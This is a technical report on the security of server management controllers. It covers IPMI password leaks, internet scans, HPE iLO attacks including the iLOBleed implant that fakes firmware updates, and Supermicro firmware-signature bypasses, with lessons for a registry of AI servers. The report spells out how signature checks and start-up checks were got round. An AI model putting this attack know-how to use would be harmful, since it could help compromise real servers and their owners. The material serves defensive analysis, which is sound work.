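Administrators can usually switch off suite 0 and the blank account, but to stop the password leak they generally have to turn IPMI off or block access to it. An unusual account name also helps, because the caller has to name an account that exists.

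### The surveys of 2013 and 2014

Farmer published his first long paper on these flaws in January 2013. That July the US government's computer emergency team drew partly on his work for an alert, CISA's *Risks of Using the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI)*, which warned that one IPMI password could give access to every machine in a managed group. Farmer wrote that large organisations commonly had groups of 100,000 servers or more with the same password.

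The alert also told owners disposing of old servers to destroy the flash chip or the motherboard if the manufacturer gave no way to erase the passwords. An identity key stored as a file in the same flash would also pass to whoever bought the server second-hand.

Two surveys in 2013 counted BMCs exposed to the internet. Moore, then at Rapid7, sent IPMI queries across the internet and found about 308,000 BMCs, as SecurityWeek reported. Of these, 195,000 supported only the older IPMI 1.5, which has no encryption. *Illuminating the Security Issues with Lights-Out Server Management*, by Bonkoski and Halderman (2013) at the University of Michigan, describes a scan of web servers that found more than 100,000 BMCs by looking for the default certificates of Supermicro, Dell and HP. This total is smaller at least partly because the scan covered only three makes and missed any BMC whose owner had replaced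 the certificate.

Farmer and Moore scanned again in May 2014 and found 230,000 BMCs. Computerworld reported that Farmer used a list of 4.7 million words and a consumer iMac to recover passwords from 30% of them.

The table below compares these scans with two from 2026. The 2014 percentages almost certainly refer to BMCs running IPMI 2.0, because IPMI 1.5 has neither flaw.

| Scan of the public internet | BMCs or addresses counted | Leaked a password code | Accepted suite 0 |
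|---|---|---|---|
| Moore, 2013 (SecurityWeek) | 113,000 running IPMI 2.0 | 99,000 (88%) | 53,000 (47%) |
| Farmer and Moore, 2014 (Computerworld) | About 122,000 running IPMI 2.0 | 83% | About 60% |
| Lava, May 2026 (Help Net Security) | 36,872 answering IPMI | 24,650 (67%) | Not reported |
| Moore, 2026 | 40,634 answering IPMI | 24,129 (59%) | 697 (1.7%) |

Far fewer BMCs now answer IPMI on the public internet. The number that accept cipher suite 0 has also fallen, but probably by less than it appears, because the two counts measure different things. Rapid7's 2013 tool flagged a BMC as soon as it agreed to open a suite 0 session, while Moore's count of 697 covers hosts that completed one. About 19,000 other hosts still list suite 0 as an option.

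Company networks show much less improvement. Moore also tested a sample of corporate devices, and of the 72,996 that answered IPMI, 61,817 (85%) leaked a password code. That rate is close to the internet figure in 2013. Moore notes that internet-facing machines have a strong survivor bias, presumably because attackers or owners have already dealt with many of the worst ones.

### How the 2026 study found 123 flaws

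Moore presented the new study in August 2026 at Black Hat and DEF CON, two security conferences. The researchers collected 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors, unpacked those they could, converted the machine code into a readable form and looked for missing checks. They then tried to disprove each suspected flaw, often by running the firmware in an emulator.

AI language models did much of the reading, processing 38 billion tokens (fragments of text) in about a month. The slides list 396 failed experiments and 123 confirmed findings across 31 vendors. Of the confirmed findings, nine are critical, 14 are high-severity and 100 are less serious. The researchers tested on nine physical servers from two vendors, so the evidence for other vendors comes mainly from reading and emulating firmware.

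The list is probably incomplete. In one comparison, eight AI models each read the same HPE firmware, and the researchers tracked 12 issues in it. All eight models reported the same six issues, but only one model found each of the last two. Any issue that all eight missed would not appear in the comparison.

Most of the 123 flaws are useful only to someone who can already log in. The exceptions are four chains of flaws, in three vendors' software, that give administrator access to someone without a login. Some BMCs accepted login messages out of order and opened a session without properly checking the password. Others checked a message's signature only if the message was marked as signed, instead of enforcing the protection agreed at the start of the session. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* names eight affected product families, including OpenBMC and the BMCs of Supermicro, HPE and Dell.

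### From 2.0% to 22.9%, and of what

The main result is the share of devices that an attacker could easily take over without a credential. Moore calculated this share for the same devices and firmware twice, first with only the flaws known before the study and then with the new ones added.

| | Public internet | Corporate sample |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 125,430 | 130,448 |
| Open without a credential, earlier flaws only | 2,481 (2.0%) | 10,776 (8.3%) |
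| Open without a credential, new flaws included | 28,785 (22.9%) | 38,119 (29.2%) |
| Leaked a password code | 23,288 (18.6%) | 61,817 (47.4%) |

The last row is separate because an attacker still has to guess the password. The study's figures for this row are also easy to mix up. The slides give 23,288 leaking hosts here, or 18.6% of 125,430 devices, and 24,129 elsewhere, or 59.4% of the 40,634 that answered IPMI. Both counts are reasonable, and the two percentages describe almost the same machines.

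Decoys lower the internet percentages because the scanner did not test them for flaws, but Moore kept them in the totals. Of the 126,151 hosts that answered the internet scan (a slightly different total from the table's), 27,796 looked like traps that researchers and security firms set to attract attackers. If the table's 125,430 devices include about as many decoys, the share of real devices open without a credential is about 29%, almost the same as in the corporate sample. That sample contained no decoys, but it isn't random. It probably comes from runZero's customers, who may look after their networks better or worse than average.

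The size of the jump also depends on which BMCs count as already open before the study. In the DEF CON version of the talk, Moore includes default and weak passwords, and the internet share rises from 8% to 21% instead of from 2.0% to 22.9%. The corporate share rises from 12% to 30%. TechSpot's *Thousands of server motherboards are vulnerable to controller flaws* (2026) gives different figures, with 86,000 exposed BMCs and a critical flaw in 54% of them. The slides are the better source because they give the count behind each percentage.

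The new flaws make a large difference on any of these measures. A registry that assessed these BMCs by their known flaws in early 2026 would have classed most of them as safe from strangers, and within months that classification would have been wrong for a large minority. An assessment made when a server is registered can therefore go out of date even if nobody changes the server.

### Lava's count, and two GPU servers

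Lava's scan on 6 May 2026 produced results similar to Moore's. The two studies aren't fully independent, because both found targets through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. The counts also aren't exact numbers of servers because, as BTW Media points out, several machines can share one address and addresses get reassigned.

Lava went beyond Moore's headline figures and tested how guessable the passwords were. On 2,340 of the addresses, a named account such as "root" had a password from a public word list. Another test found that the blank username had a weak password on 6,240 addresses, about one in six. Moore found that a similar share of hosts, 7,614 of 40,634, accepted a login with no username.

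Lava also tested two neighbouring addresses at a US company that rents out GPU servers and permits such tests. Both belonged to recent Supermicro boards, and Lava recovered both factory passwords from the leaked codes. It did not log in, and the rental company closed the hole. Supermicro told Lava that it would consider longer passwords on future hardware.

Each of those passwords was unique to its server, but they were too short for that to protect them. According to Moore, equipment at the factory, rather than the BMC, chooses the factory password and sends it to the board. Somebody there could keep a copy, as with the factory-injected identity keys in section 1.

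### Private keys that anyone can download

A BMC's web server uses a private key to prove its identity to browsers. Moore found 13,669 hosts whose private key was in published firmware. Anyone who downloads the firmware can extract the key and impersonate any BMC that uses it, without breaking into one, so a signature from such a key proves at most that the signer has a copy of the firmware.

This problem was already known in 2013, when Rapid7's *Supermicro IPMI Firmware Vulnerabilities* reported that one version of Supermicro's firmware contained fixed private keys for both the web page and SSH, a protocol for remote text commands. The owner could replace the web key but not the SSH key.

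Another 24,604 hosts in Moore's study used the vendor's default certificate, which means their owners never installed their own. The private keys were not necessarily public, but a registry would have to check that each server had its own key before relying on these certificates to tell servers apart.

A leaked certificate authority key is worse than a leaked device key because an attacker can use it to issue new certificates as well as copy existing ones. Moore notes that AMI, whose firmware many server makers use, published the private key of a certificate authority inside its firmware. A registry that accepted certificates from such an authority could register servers that do not exist.

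Moore's attempt to match BMCs with their servers shows another limit of network identity. Using public records and information the devices disclosed, the researchers located the server for only 2,758 of 87,735 controllers, about 3%. They were working from outside, and an owner could easily report which server each BMC manages, but the registry would then have to rely on the owner's claim.

### Where the password key is kept

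Section 1 used three vendors' password stores as examples of where a key can be kept. Moore's comparison also shows how much access one extracted key gives.

| BMC software | Where the decryption key is | What one extracted key opens |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBMC | Derived from a file beside the encrypted passwords | Every account on that unit |
| Supermicro | Compiled into public firmware | The password store of any unit running that family of firmware |
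| Lenovo XCC | Protected by a security chip on each board | The password store of that board |

To get the passwords of 1,000 Supermicro servers, an attacker has to extract only one key but still needs a copy of each server's password store. With OpenBMC, the attacker has to extract 1,000 keys, but anyone who controls a server's BMC or its flash chip can easily read that server's key. Lenovo's design also requires 1,000 extractions, each from a chip built to protect the key. Identity keys kept in these three places would differ in the same way in how hard they are to extract.

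Even Lenovo's chip can't keep the passwords from a compromised BMC, because the BMC needs each one in readable form to answer an IPMI login. An attacker with full control of the BMC's software could wait for a login and read the password then. A flaw analysed in todb's *CVE-2024-38508, an N-day story* (runZero, 2026) gave attackers such control of Lenovo's XCC2 BMC. A signing key held in a chip like Lenovo's avoids this problem, because the BMC never needs to read it.

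Huawei encrypted the firmware of its older BMCs and kept the decryption key in a security chip on the board. Moore found no way to decrypt the firmware without the hardware. But if Huawei sent the same encrypted file to every customer, all the chips presumably hold the same key, and an attacker who extracted it from one could decrypt the firmware for all of them. A registry should therefore ask whether each unit has its own key, as well as whether the key is stored in a chip.

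### From a leaked password to a signing key

Plumb (2026), in *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands*, reports that IPMI, Redfish and the BMC's web page often share the same accounts. An attacker who guesses a BMC password through IPMI can therefore often use it to log in to the other two. On a system like NVIDIA's switch tray, a stolen Redfish login would let the attacker send a registry's nonce to an eRoT and get back a genuine signature.

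The attacker could then impersonate the server from anywhere, as long as the server stayed online and the password still worked. The private key would stay in the eRoT, so changing the password would end the access unless the attacker had also planted something in the BMC. A copied key, by contrast, would still work after the password was changed.

An attacker with an administrator account would usually also need control of the BMC's operating system to copy an identity key, and that system would have to be able to read the key. Moore showed that an administrator could gain full control on several products. A registry should therefore assume that a leaked password also exposes any key stored in the BMC's own flash, though it need not assume this for a key in a separate chip that only signs.

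A dishonest owner already has the password, but a leak gives them an excuse if the server stops answering or sends odd reports. They can blame an intruder, and because leaks are so common, the registry would struggle to prove otherwise.

Recoverable storage is also a risk for the registry. If the registry used one password for its accounts on all registered BMCs, and those BMCs supported IPMI, any owner who extracted that password from one machine could log in to everybody else's. The registry would need a different, long random password for each server, unless owners ran the requests on its behalf.

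## HPE iLO: a server identity kept in the BMC, and a hidden implant

HPE puts an identity key inside its BMC, which it calls iLO (Integrated Lights-Out), whereas NVIDIA keeps its identity keys outside the BMC. From iLO 5 onwards, the factory can give each unit its own key and certificate, which makes iLO the closest existing product to a server identity kept in the BMC. iLO also has a long record of break-ins, and on iLO 5 researchers gained control of the firmware that would use such a key. None of the attacks described below extracted an identity key, but that is weak reassurance because several were on iLO 4, which probably had none to extract.

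### The identities HPE installs

The iLO identity follows IEEE 802.1AR, a standard for proving which device is joining a network. The manufacturer issues an initial device identity (IDevID), and the owner usually issues a locally significant one (LDevID). HPE's security guide for iLO 5 and iLO 6 servers (2024) describes the IDevID as permanent, meaning that it has no expiry date and nobody can change it.

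The factory includes an IDevID only if the buyer orders it as a separate item, according to HPE's *セキュアゼロタッチオンボーディング動画 解説資料*, a Japanese guide to connecting new servers. A registry would have to make that option a condition of sale.

HPE mainly uses the identity to bring new servers online without manual set-up. iLO connects to a network switch or to HPE's cloud management service, presents its certificate and proves it has the private key. The proof covers fresh random data from the switch or service, so it works much like the challenge in section 1. But if the owner has installed an LDevID, iLO uses that to join the network instead. The owner chooses what the LDevID certificate contains, so a registry should accept only a certificate chain that ends at HPE's root key.

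HPE can also install identities whose private keys are in the server's TPM. One identifies the server, and another signs reports about what the host booted. iLO provides the certificates for both, but HPE intends the host's operating system to use the TPM's identity key. A registry that relied on that key would depend on the customer's software, as it does with NVIDIA's GPU reports. The TPM is optional on servers with iLO 5, though HPE includes one in every server in Gen11, the generation that introduced iLO 6.

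### Where iLO keeps the private key

Hitachi Vantara sells servers with iLO under its own brand. Its *Hitachi Advanced Server HA800 G6 Series Compute Security Reference Guide* (2025) states that the private key of each factory identity is "protected by the iLO or the TPM chip it is bound to". For iLO 5 and iLO 6, this doesn't establish whether iLO's main processor can read the key or can only request signatures. Someone who takes over the firmware could copy the identity in the first case but not in the second. HPE's *FIPS 140-2 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2024) for iLO 5 lists the keys in its cryptographic module, and a registry should check how each is stored before relying on the certificate.

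iLO's firmware must at least be able to use the key, because it makes the connections that the key authenticates. Whoever controls the firmware can therefore probably obtain signatures, even if the key itself never leaves the hardware.

iLO 7 has a separate security processor on the system board, which HPE calls a secure enclave. Hitachi Vantara describes it as resistant to tampering and to attacks that infer a key from side effects such as power use. HPE advertises support for FIPS 140-3 Level 3, the second-highest level in a US government standard for cryptographic hardware. The enclave stores keys and certificates, so the identity keys are probably there, although the published description is mostly about keys for encrypting data. If they are, iLO 7's identity belongs to the strongest grade in section 1, alongside NVIDIA's eRoT keys.

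Hitachi Vantara lists six factory credentials for what appear to be its iLO 7 servers. They come in pairs, with one key for identity and one for attestation:

| Where the private keys are | What the certificates identify |
|---|---|
| iLO | The circuit board that carries iLO and the TPM |
| iLO | The whole server, by its chassis serial number |
| TPM | The whole server |

Hitachi Vantara recommends the whole-server credentials for nearly every purpose. But iLO and the TPM are both on the circuit board, so the keys for those credentials are there too. If someone moved the board to another chassis, the certificates would presumably still give the old chassis's serial number. A registry's operators would notice only if an inspector compared that number with the one on the new chassis.

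### When a technician replaces the board

HPE's repair procedure shows how serial numbers and keys differ when a failed system board is replaced. *Replace the system board on a server that has a server profile* covers servers managed with OneView, HPE's management software. The new board must receive the old server's serial number and product ID. A service representative usually makes the change, but the owner can do it too.

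A private key that never leaves its chip can't be moved to the new board along with the serial number. After a legitimate repair, the registry would probably see the registered serial number with a new key. It would see the same thing if the owner had sold the registered server and given its serial number to another one. The old board presumably keeps its key, so if it still works, someone could install it in a different chassis, where it would identify itself as the registered server. A registry would need HPE to confirm each repair, and would have to revoke the old certificate or verify that the old board was destroyed.

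On some newer servers, iLO is on a removable module instead of the main board. An HPE notice, republished in 2025 by the product-defect database BugZero, lists six such models, including the DL380a Gen12, which HPE builds to hold GPUs. After replacing the module or the main board, a technician has to bind the two together using an iLO login. The server's owner has that login, so binding probably wouldn't stop the owner from moving the module to another server. The notice does not cover what happens to the identity certificates.

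### The record so far

The published attacks on iLO differ mainly in the access they need and in how close they come to a key.

| Attack | Generation | Access needed | Fix | What the attacker reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2017-12542 | iLO 4 | Network connection, no login | Version 2.53 | Control of the firmware |
| Bypass of start-up checks, 2018 and 2021 | iLO 5 | Ability to write to iLO's flash chip | Partial, because the chip still accepts old flawed firmware | Control of firmware that could use an identity key |
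| Recovery of firmware-decryption keys, 2021 | iLO 5 | A login, then physical access | HPE patched the flaw that exposed the first key | Keys shared by the product line, not identity keys |
| Attack from the host, 2021 | iLO 5 | Control of the host's operating system | Version 2.41 | Code running in iLO, and its users' passwords |
| iLOBleed, reported in 2021 | iLO 4 | Ability to replace the firmware | An ordinary update does not remove it | Control of the firmware |
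| Factory record, 2026 | iLO 4 | Network connection, no login | None announced with the finding | Serial number and factory password |

### Administrator access without a login

CVE-2017-12542 let anyone who could reach iLO 4's web server act as an administrator. The server copied part of each request into a fixed space in memory without checking its length, so an oversized request could overwrite the marker iLO uses to recognize requests from its own host. This bypassed the login because iLO 4 accepts requests from its host without a password, as Moore confirmed from the firmware. Moore calls this the most exploited iLO flaw and says attackers used it in 2017 and 2018.

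In 2018 the security researchers Fabien Périgaud, Alexandre Gazet and Joffrey Czarny showed that an attacker could also plant a backdoor in iLO 4's firmware. An attacker who could write to iLO 4's flash chip could alter both the firmware and the code that was supposed to check it. HPE did not introduce a firmware check anchored in the iLO chip itself until iLO 5.

Anyone who controls iLO 4 can also access the host's memory. In 2019 Czarny, Gazet and a third researcher used that access to recover encryption keys from a computer that the NotPetya malware had locked. The same access would expose an identity key that host software kept in ordinary memory, but not a key inside a TPM.

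HPE's fix closed the web server flaw for owners who installed it. A dishonest owner can already log in, so only the backdoor is useful to them.

### Old signatures that iLO 5 still accepts

iLO 5 starts in five stages. Code built into the chip checks HPE's signature on a first bootloader. A second bootloader follows, then a kernel (the core of the operating system), and finally an application image, which contains the web server, the login system and most other functions. Each stage has to check the next, so one faulty stage undermines everything after it.

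Périgaud, Gazet and Czarny found such a fault in the kernel in 2018. The fault let iLO 5 start an application image they had modified. HPE corrected later kernels, but the old one still had a valid HPE signature, and the chip had no mechanism for revoking it.

In *HPE iLO 5 security*, Gazet, Périgaud and Czarny (2021) combined the old kernel with a modified copy of newer firmware and wrote the result directly to the flash chip. The server started the combined firmware. They concluded that the start-up protection was permanently broken because the hardware could not revoke old components.

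Physical access may not always be necessary. An earlier flaw in iLO 5's update software had let the researchers write modified firmware to the flash chip, and HPE fixed it in June 2018. In 2021 the researchers could still reinstall a release from before that fix on the older of their two test servers, but not on the newer one.

In its 2024 guide, HPE calls inserting malicious code "virtually impossible" and claims that the start-up check works even against an attacker with physical access. The 2021 result contradicts this for the two iLO 5 servers tested, unless HPE has since changed the hardware.

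For a registry, this is the most serious finding on iLO. The owner already has the server, the time and the login, and needs only firmware that HPE once signed. With modified firmware, the owner could probably have iLO prove its factory identity while sending false information about the server. The researchers did not attempt this, and their paper does not report finding an identity key.

### Keys that are the same in every iLO 5

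HPE encrypted iLO 5's firmware in two layers from version 2 onwards, so Gazet and colleagues had to recover the decryption keys to study it. To decrypt the outer layer, they used secret values from the chip, which they read by logging in and exploiting a known flaw in iLO's text command service. iLO calculates the inner layer's key from values in the chip every time it starts.

HPE distributes the same encrypted files to its customers, so every iLO 5 that can use them must arrive at the same key. The key could therefore never identify a single server. But the way iLO 5 calculates it is relevant to identity, because HPE seems to have intended something like DICE, the method in section 1 that ties a key to the firmware. Let *u* be the secret values in the chip and *h* a fingerprint of the first bootloader. The calculation should have started from

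seed = SHA-384(*h* ‖ *u*)

If someone changed the bootloader, *h* would change, and so would the seed and the key. But the cryptographic hardware ignored *h*, because the firmware had only partly filled the hardware's input. It hashed *u* followed by part of *u* again:

seed = SHA-384(*u* ‖ part of *u*)

The seed therefore did not depend on the bootloader. The firmware also read the result before the hardware had finished, so the first four bytes came from an intermediate step. Later in the calculation, the hardware hashed fewer bytes than intended. HPE's encryption process presumably reproduces all three errors, since the files decrypt correctly.

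These mistakes went unnoticed in normal use because they were the same in every unit. An identity key with the same fault would also pass every challenge, but it would give no evidence about the firmware. A registry therefore has good reason to test whether a key depends on the firmware, by changing the firmware and checking that the key changes.

The researchers found no vulnerability in the calculation despite these errors, but anyone who can read the right part of the chip's memory can repeat it. If HPE derives iLO 5's identity key from values that the main processor can read, an attacker who controls the firmware could copy the identity. The paper does not show that HPE derives the key this way.

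iLO 5 did keep some other secrets within the firmware's reach. The researchers found that a debugging function accessible from the host failed to check the length of its input, which let them run code inside iLO. They used it to recover the passwords of iLO's users. The password file was encrypted, but the key was in a second file, much as in OpenBMC. HPE fixed the debugging flaw in March 2021, a month after the report.

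### iLOBleed and the false update

In 2021 the Iranian security firm Amnpardaz reported iLOBleed, an implant that had been in iLO 4 firmware since about 2020. It could wipe the host's disks on command. Reinstalling the host's operating system or replacing its disks didn't remove the implant, because it was in iLO's own flash memory.

To install iLOBleed, an attacker had to replace iLO 4's firmware, which was probably possible through a flaw like CVE-2017-12542 or through full control of the host. Once the implant was running, no hardware check could reject it at the next start.

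On iLO, the running firmware carries out updates, so when an administrator uploaded clean firmware to remove the implant, the implant handled the installation. Moore describes how iLOBleed remained in place and simulated the upgrade, so the administrator saw an update that appeared to have worked.

A firmware version number is therefore only as reliable as the firmware that reports it. Suppose a registry requires every iLO to run a release that fixes a particular flaw, and checks each one's version through Redfish. An implant can report the required version even if the iLO isn't running it, and the registry can't detect the false report from the Redfish response alone.

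An identity key doesn't solve this if the same firmware controls the key. An implant on a newer iLO could complete the cryptographic proof with the genuine factory key and then report a false firmware version over the same connection, which would be misuse in place.

A registry needs a measurement from a part that the implant cannot control, as when NVIDIA's eRoT reads the BMC's firmware directly from flash. The measurement also has to cover every stage of start-up. Gazet and colleagues noticed that iLO 5's hardware still held a fingerprint of the first bootloader, left over from the chip's check. In their modified firmware, that bootloader and the kernel were both genuine, so a signed report of the first stage alone would have been accurate but missed the change.

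Even with a full measurement, a verifier needs an up-to-date list of acceptable firmware. A verifier that accepted anything with an HPE signature would have accepted the old kernel, as the chip did.

### An iLO 4 record that anyone could read

The 2026 finding concerns a small record in iLO 4's memory that holds the serial number, the default user name, the factory password and a licence key. Moore does not list a signing key among the record's fields.

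The attack needs a network connection but no login, and it works because two checks failed. First, SSH, the text command service, got the size of an extremely long message wrong and let it overwrite memory, so an attacker could run code before logging in. Second, the service inside iLO that returns the record checked that a request stayed within the record's limits but not who sent it. Moore tested the attack on a real server and logged in as an administrator with the password it returned. Software with full control of the host could read the same record in two other ways.

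The factory password works only if the owner hasn't changed it. Moore guessed passwords offline from the codes that IPMI leaks and found 694 iLO units in service that still used it. Only six of them were on the public internet.

This record would give a registry only weak evidence that a server is the one HPE shipped. HPE's factory password differs from unit to unit, but the 2026 attack shows that a stranger could have obtained both the password and the serial number from iLO 4 over the network. Some sellers make them even easier to obtain by showing them in resale listings. Moore collected 11 pairs of serial numbers and passwords from photographs of labels and boxes in such listings.

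It is unclear which versions of iLO 4 have the flaw. The code for the internal service comes from version 2.30, which is older than the 2017 fix. The last version HPE released is 2.82. runZero is withholding details of the 2026 flaws until it finishes coordinating with the manufacturers. If 2.82 is vulnerable, HPE would have to resume updates for an old product to fix it.

### How much applies to iLO 6 and iLO 7

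The attacks on iLO 4 and iLO 5 do not show that iLO 6 or iLO 7 has the same flaws. runZero lists HPE iLO among the products its 2026 findings affect, but does not specify generations. Moore's password counts are also a poor guide to the newer generations, because the only complete search was for eight-digit passwords and newer units may use letters as well. Moore found factory passwords on 669 of 7,816 iLO 4 units, one of 4,185 iLO 5 units and none of 2,342 iLO 6 units.

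iLO 6 has more in common with the older generations than iLO 7 does. In the default settings of both iLO 5 and iLO 6, software with full rights on the host can manage iLO without a password, according to HPE's programming documentation. That doesn't give the software a signing key, but it does mean that whoever controls the host can also change iLO's settings.

iLO 7 removes that channel and requires host software to log in. HPE also lists SSH among the features it has deprecated in iLO 7, so the network route in the 2026 attack probably doesn't exist there. With the secure enclave as well, iLO 7 is a more credible place for an identity key than any earlier iLO.

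HPE also signs iLO 7's firmware with an algorithm designed to resist quantum computers, which makes signatures harder to forge. But the iLO 5 researchers reused an old signature that the chip still accepted, rather than forging one. Before relying on an iLO 6 or iLO 7 identity, a registry should therefore ask HPE whether the hardware can permanently reject firmware that HPE signed and later found unsafe.

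## Supermicro: firmware signature checks bypassed after each repair

Supermicro signs its BMC firmware, and a BMC is supposed to reject any update without a valid signature. Researchers got altered firmware past this check, and did so again after each of two repairs, without forging a signature or stealing a key. Supermicro builds many AI servers around NVIDIA's HGX board, so a registry needs to know what it can still learn from a BMC whose firmware may not be genuine.

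### How the BMC checks an update

An administrator updates the BMC by uploading a firmware image, a single file containing what will go into the BMC's flash chip. Its regions include a bootloader, a kernel and a file system full of programs. Anton Ivanov works for Binarly, a company that sells firmware-scanning tools and found four of the five flaws in this check. The check has three steps, as Ivanov (2025), in *Broken Trust*, explains:

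1. The BMC reads Supermicro's public key from its own flash and takes the signature from the uploaded file.
2. It reads a table in the uploaded file that gives the position and size of each signed region. It joins those regions end to end and computes a fingerprint of the result.
3. It uses the public key to check the signature against the fingerprint. If they match, it installs the update.

If the table lists regions *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, the fingerprint is usually

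*d* = SHA-512(*r*₁ ‖ *r*₂ ‖ … ‖ *r*ₙ)

The cryptography is sound, but the BMC takes the table from the uploaded file, so whoever prepares the file also chooses what the BMC hashes.

Altering the kernel would normally change *d*, and the signature would no longer match. But an attacker can move the genuine kernel data to unused space in the file and put the altered data in its place. If the table points to the genuine data, the BMC hashes the same bytes in the same order and gets the same *d*. The signature still matches, even though the BMC will run the altered kernel at the next start.

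Supermicro signs the table, which should prevent this, but the BMC could read the attacker's table and then hash a saved copy of the genuine one.

Supermicro's older boards run this check in the BMC's ordinary operating system. The X13SEM-F, a newer board, ran it in OP-TEE, a protected environment separate from the BMC's Linux system. Both versions trusted the table in the file, so running the check in OP-TEE made no difference.

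### Three rounds of patches

| Flaw | Patch | Board Binarly tested | What the BMC failed to check | Severity out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-10237 | January 2025 | X12STW-F | Whether the table's entries were genuine | 7.2 |
| CVE-2025-7937 | September 2025 | X12STW-F | Whether it was using the signed table | 6.6 at disclosure |
| CVE-2025-6198 | September 2025 | X13SEM-F | Whether the table's entries were genuine | 6.4 at disclosure, later 7.2 |
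| CVE-2025-12006 | January 2026 | X12STW-F | Whether the signature covered the table in use | 7.2 |
| CVE-2025-12007 | January 2026 | X13SEM-F | Whether the signature covered the whole table in use | 7.2 |

Supermicro credits Alexander Tereshkin of NVIDIA's offensive security team with finding CVE-2024-10237. Tereshkin also found two flaws in the code that reads an uploaded image. That code used size values from the file without checking them, so a malformed image could overwrite memory and run an attacker's code in the BMC.

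Supermicro's January 2025 patch restricted where regions could be and which ones the table could mark as signed. But the BMC still searched the file for a table and used the first one it found. Binarly got the BMC to accept a false table instead of the genuine one and replaced the bootloader, which runs early in the BMC's start-up. This flaw became CVE-2025-7937.

The next patch required the table to be in its proper place and some listed region to cover that place, but it did not require that region to be signed. Supermicro had also removed the restrictions from January (Ivanov, 2026, *Have you patched?*). Binarly replaced the bootloader again, and the new flaw was assigned CVE-2025-12006.

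The X13SEM-F went through a similar sequence. Binarly reported CVE-2025-6198 in May 2025, and Supermicro confirmed it in June. According to Binarly's advisory BRLY-2025-024, *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025), a firmware version released after the report still had the flaw. Supermicro's September patch checked the table's position but did not compare its size with that of the region meant to cover it, so signing a fragment was enough to pass the check. Binarly reported this in October in the same advisory, and Supermicro assigned it CVE-2025-12007.

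Both September patches blocked the file that Binarly had submitted as proof, but still let the BMC use one table and hash another. The January 2026 patch for the X12STW-F requires the two tables to be the same. On the X13SEM-F, the BMC now allows so few positions for signed regions that nobody can swap out an important one without changing the hash. After reviewing both fixes, Ivanov concluded that Supermicro had fixed the update check.

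### Why the severity scores understate the risk

To exploit any of the five flaws, an attacker must have administrator access to the BMC or trick an administrator into installing the file. Under the standard scoring formula, a flaw with the same effects but no login requirement would score 9.8 instead of 7.2.

The higher number is more accurate for a registry, because a dishonest owner already has the login and gains the ability to run firmware Supermicro never approved.

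Supermicro is not aware of any malicious use of the flaws. MITRE's official record for CVE-2025-6198, *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025), also lists no known exploitation. But an owner who altered the firmware of their own server would have little reason to report it, and an outside security team would rarely get a chance to inspect the server.

### A root of trust that stops at the bootloader

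The X13SEM-F is supposed to have a second check, in which its hardware root of trust verifies the BMC's firmware each time the BMC starts, regardless of how the firmware got into flash. Binarly's altered kernel ran anyway because this check covered only the bootloader, which was genuine and started the kernel without verifying it.

Binarly had already found that part of the start-up check used test keys instead of production keys. Supermicro replied that other code authenticated the image with the production keys. Ivanov argues that CVE-2025-6198 shows this answer is inadequate, because any one stage can fail.

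The limited start-up check matters more when the owner is the suspect. The patches described above protect updates that go through the BMC, but an owner with physical access could avoid the update check by writing directly to the flash chip, as researchers did with HPE's iLO 5. If the hardware still checks only the bootloader, a genuine bootloader with an altered kernel would probably start. Ivanov's 2026 review describes no change to the start-up check, so the January patches may do little against such an owner.

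Binarly was also able to install older firmware on the X13SEM-F in 2025, both before and after the September patch, although Supermicro's *Security Center* lists downgrade protection for its X12, H12, X13 and H13 product families.

The January 2026 versions reject older firmware on the two boards Ivanov tested, but only because Supermicro moved some regions and the new versions no longer allow the old positions. Supermicro kept the same signing key, so the signatures on old releases remain valid. If a January 2026 release turns out to have a flaw, the layout change won't stop an owner from reinstalling that release over a later one with the same layout.

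Ivanov also found that the new checks for the X13SEM-F run in the BMC's ordinary operating system instead of in OP-TEE. An attacker with full control of that system might be able to bypass them. Administrators don't normally have that much control, but flaws disclosed later in 2026 could provide it on some Supermicro products.

### Are AI servers affected?

Binarly demonstrated its attacks on two general-purpose boards, not on an HGX server. The evidence about AI servers comes mainly from Supermicro, whose January 2026 bulletin lists about 120 affected boards and modules. One is the X12DPG-OA6, which Supermicro has used in servers with NVIDIA's eight-GPU A100 HGX board. Another is the G1SMH-G, which carries NVIDIA's GH200, a processor and GPU in one package.

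So Supermicro acknowledges that some AI server boards had the flaws, although Binarly published no demonstration on such a board. In the bulletin, Supermicro doesn't say whether it tested each board or simply listed every board that shares the code. It gives a fixed firmware version for each, but notes that testing was continuing.

The original flaw has a closer connection to AI hardware. The vulnerability record reproduced in Exploit Intel's *CVE-2024-10237* (2025) names the X12DPG-OA6 as the affected product. Tereshkin may have found the flaw on that board, which would make sense for a researcher at NVIDIA. Binarly told the journalist Dan Goodin that some of the vulnerable machines are in AI data centres (Goodin, *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware*, 2025).

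### Code execution without a login

CVE-2024-36435 is more serious for ordinary operators because an attacker can exploit it without an account. The BMC copied data from a web request into memory without properly checking its length, so the attacker could overwrite memory and possibly run code in the BMC. CIRCL's *FKIE_CVE-2024-36435* (2024) lists selected boards from seven product families, including X12, X13 and H13. The flaw has a severity score of 9.8. Moore also credits Tereshkin with this discovery.

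Supermicro was still testing its patches when it disclosed the flaw. runZero's *Latest Supermicro BMC vulnerabilities* reports that the company advised following its secure configuration guide and setting a session timeout in the meantime. Neither would stop a dishonest owner from keeping vulnerable firmware and using the flaw to run code in the BMC. A registry that accepts reports from a Supermicro BMC would at least need independent evidence that the BMC's firmware is recent enough.

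### Which 2026 findings are Supermicro's

Nine of the 123 flaws in Moore's 2026 study are in Supermicro products. Moore's Black Hat slides replace many vendor names with letters, and a vendor's letter can change from one slide to another. Supermicro appears to be Vendor A on the slides about sessions, Vendor B on the one about BMC memory and Vendor C on the one about firmware checks. Moore's DEF CON slides make these matches possible because they describe several of the same flaws under Supermicro's name or the prefix SMC.

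| Flaw | What the BMC fails to do | What an attacker gains | Is it Supermicro's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-65216 | Enforce the protection agreed at the start of a session | Commands sent in another user's session | Probably |
| CVE-2026-65217 | Choose session numbers at random | A way to guess the number of a live session | Almost certainly |
| CVE-2026-65218 | Choose remote-console tokens at random | Control of a console session in progress | Almost certainly |
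| CVE-2026-65219 | Reject a final login message that arrives without the earlier one | A session without a password | Almost certainly |
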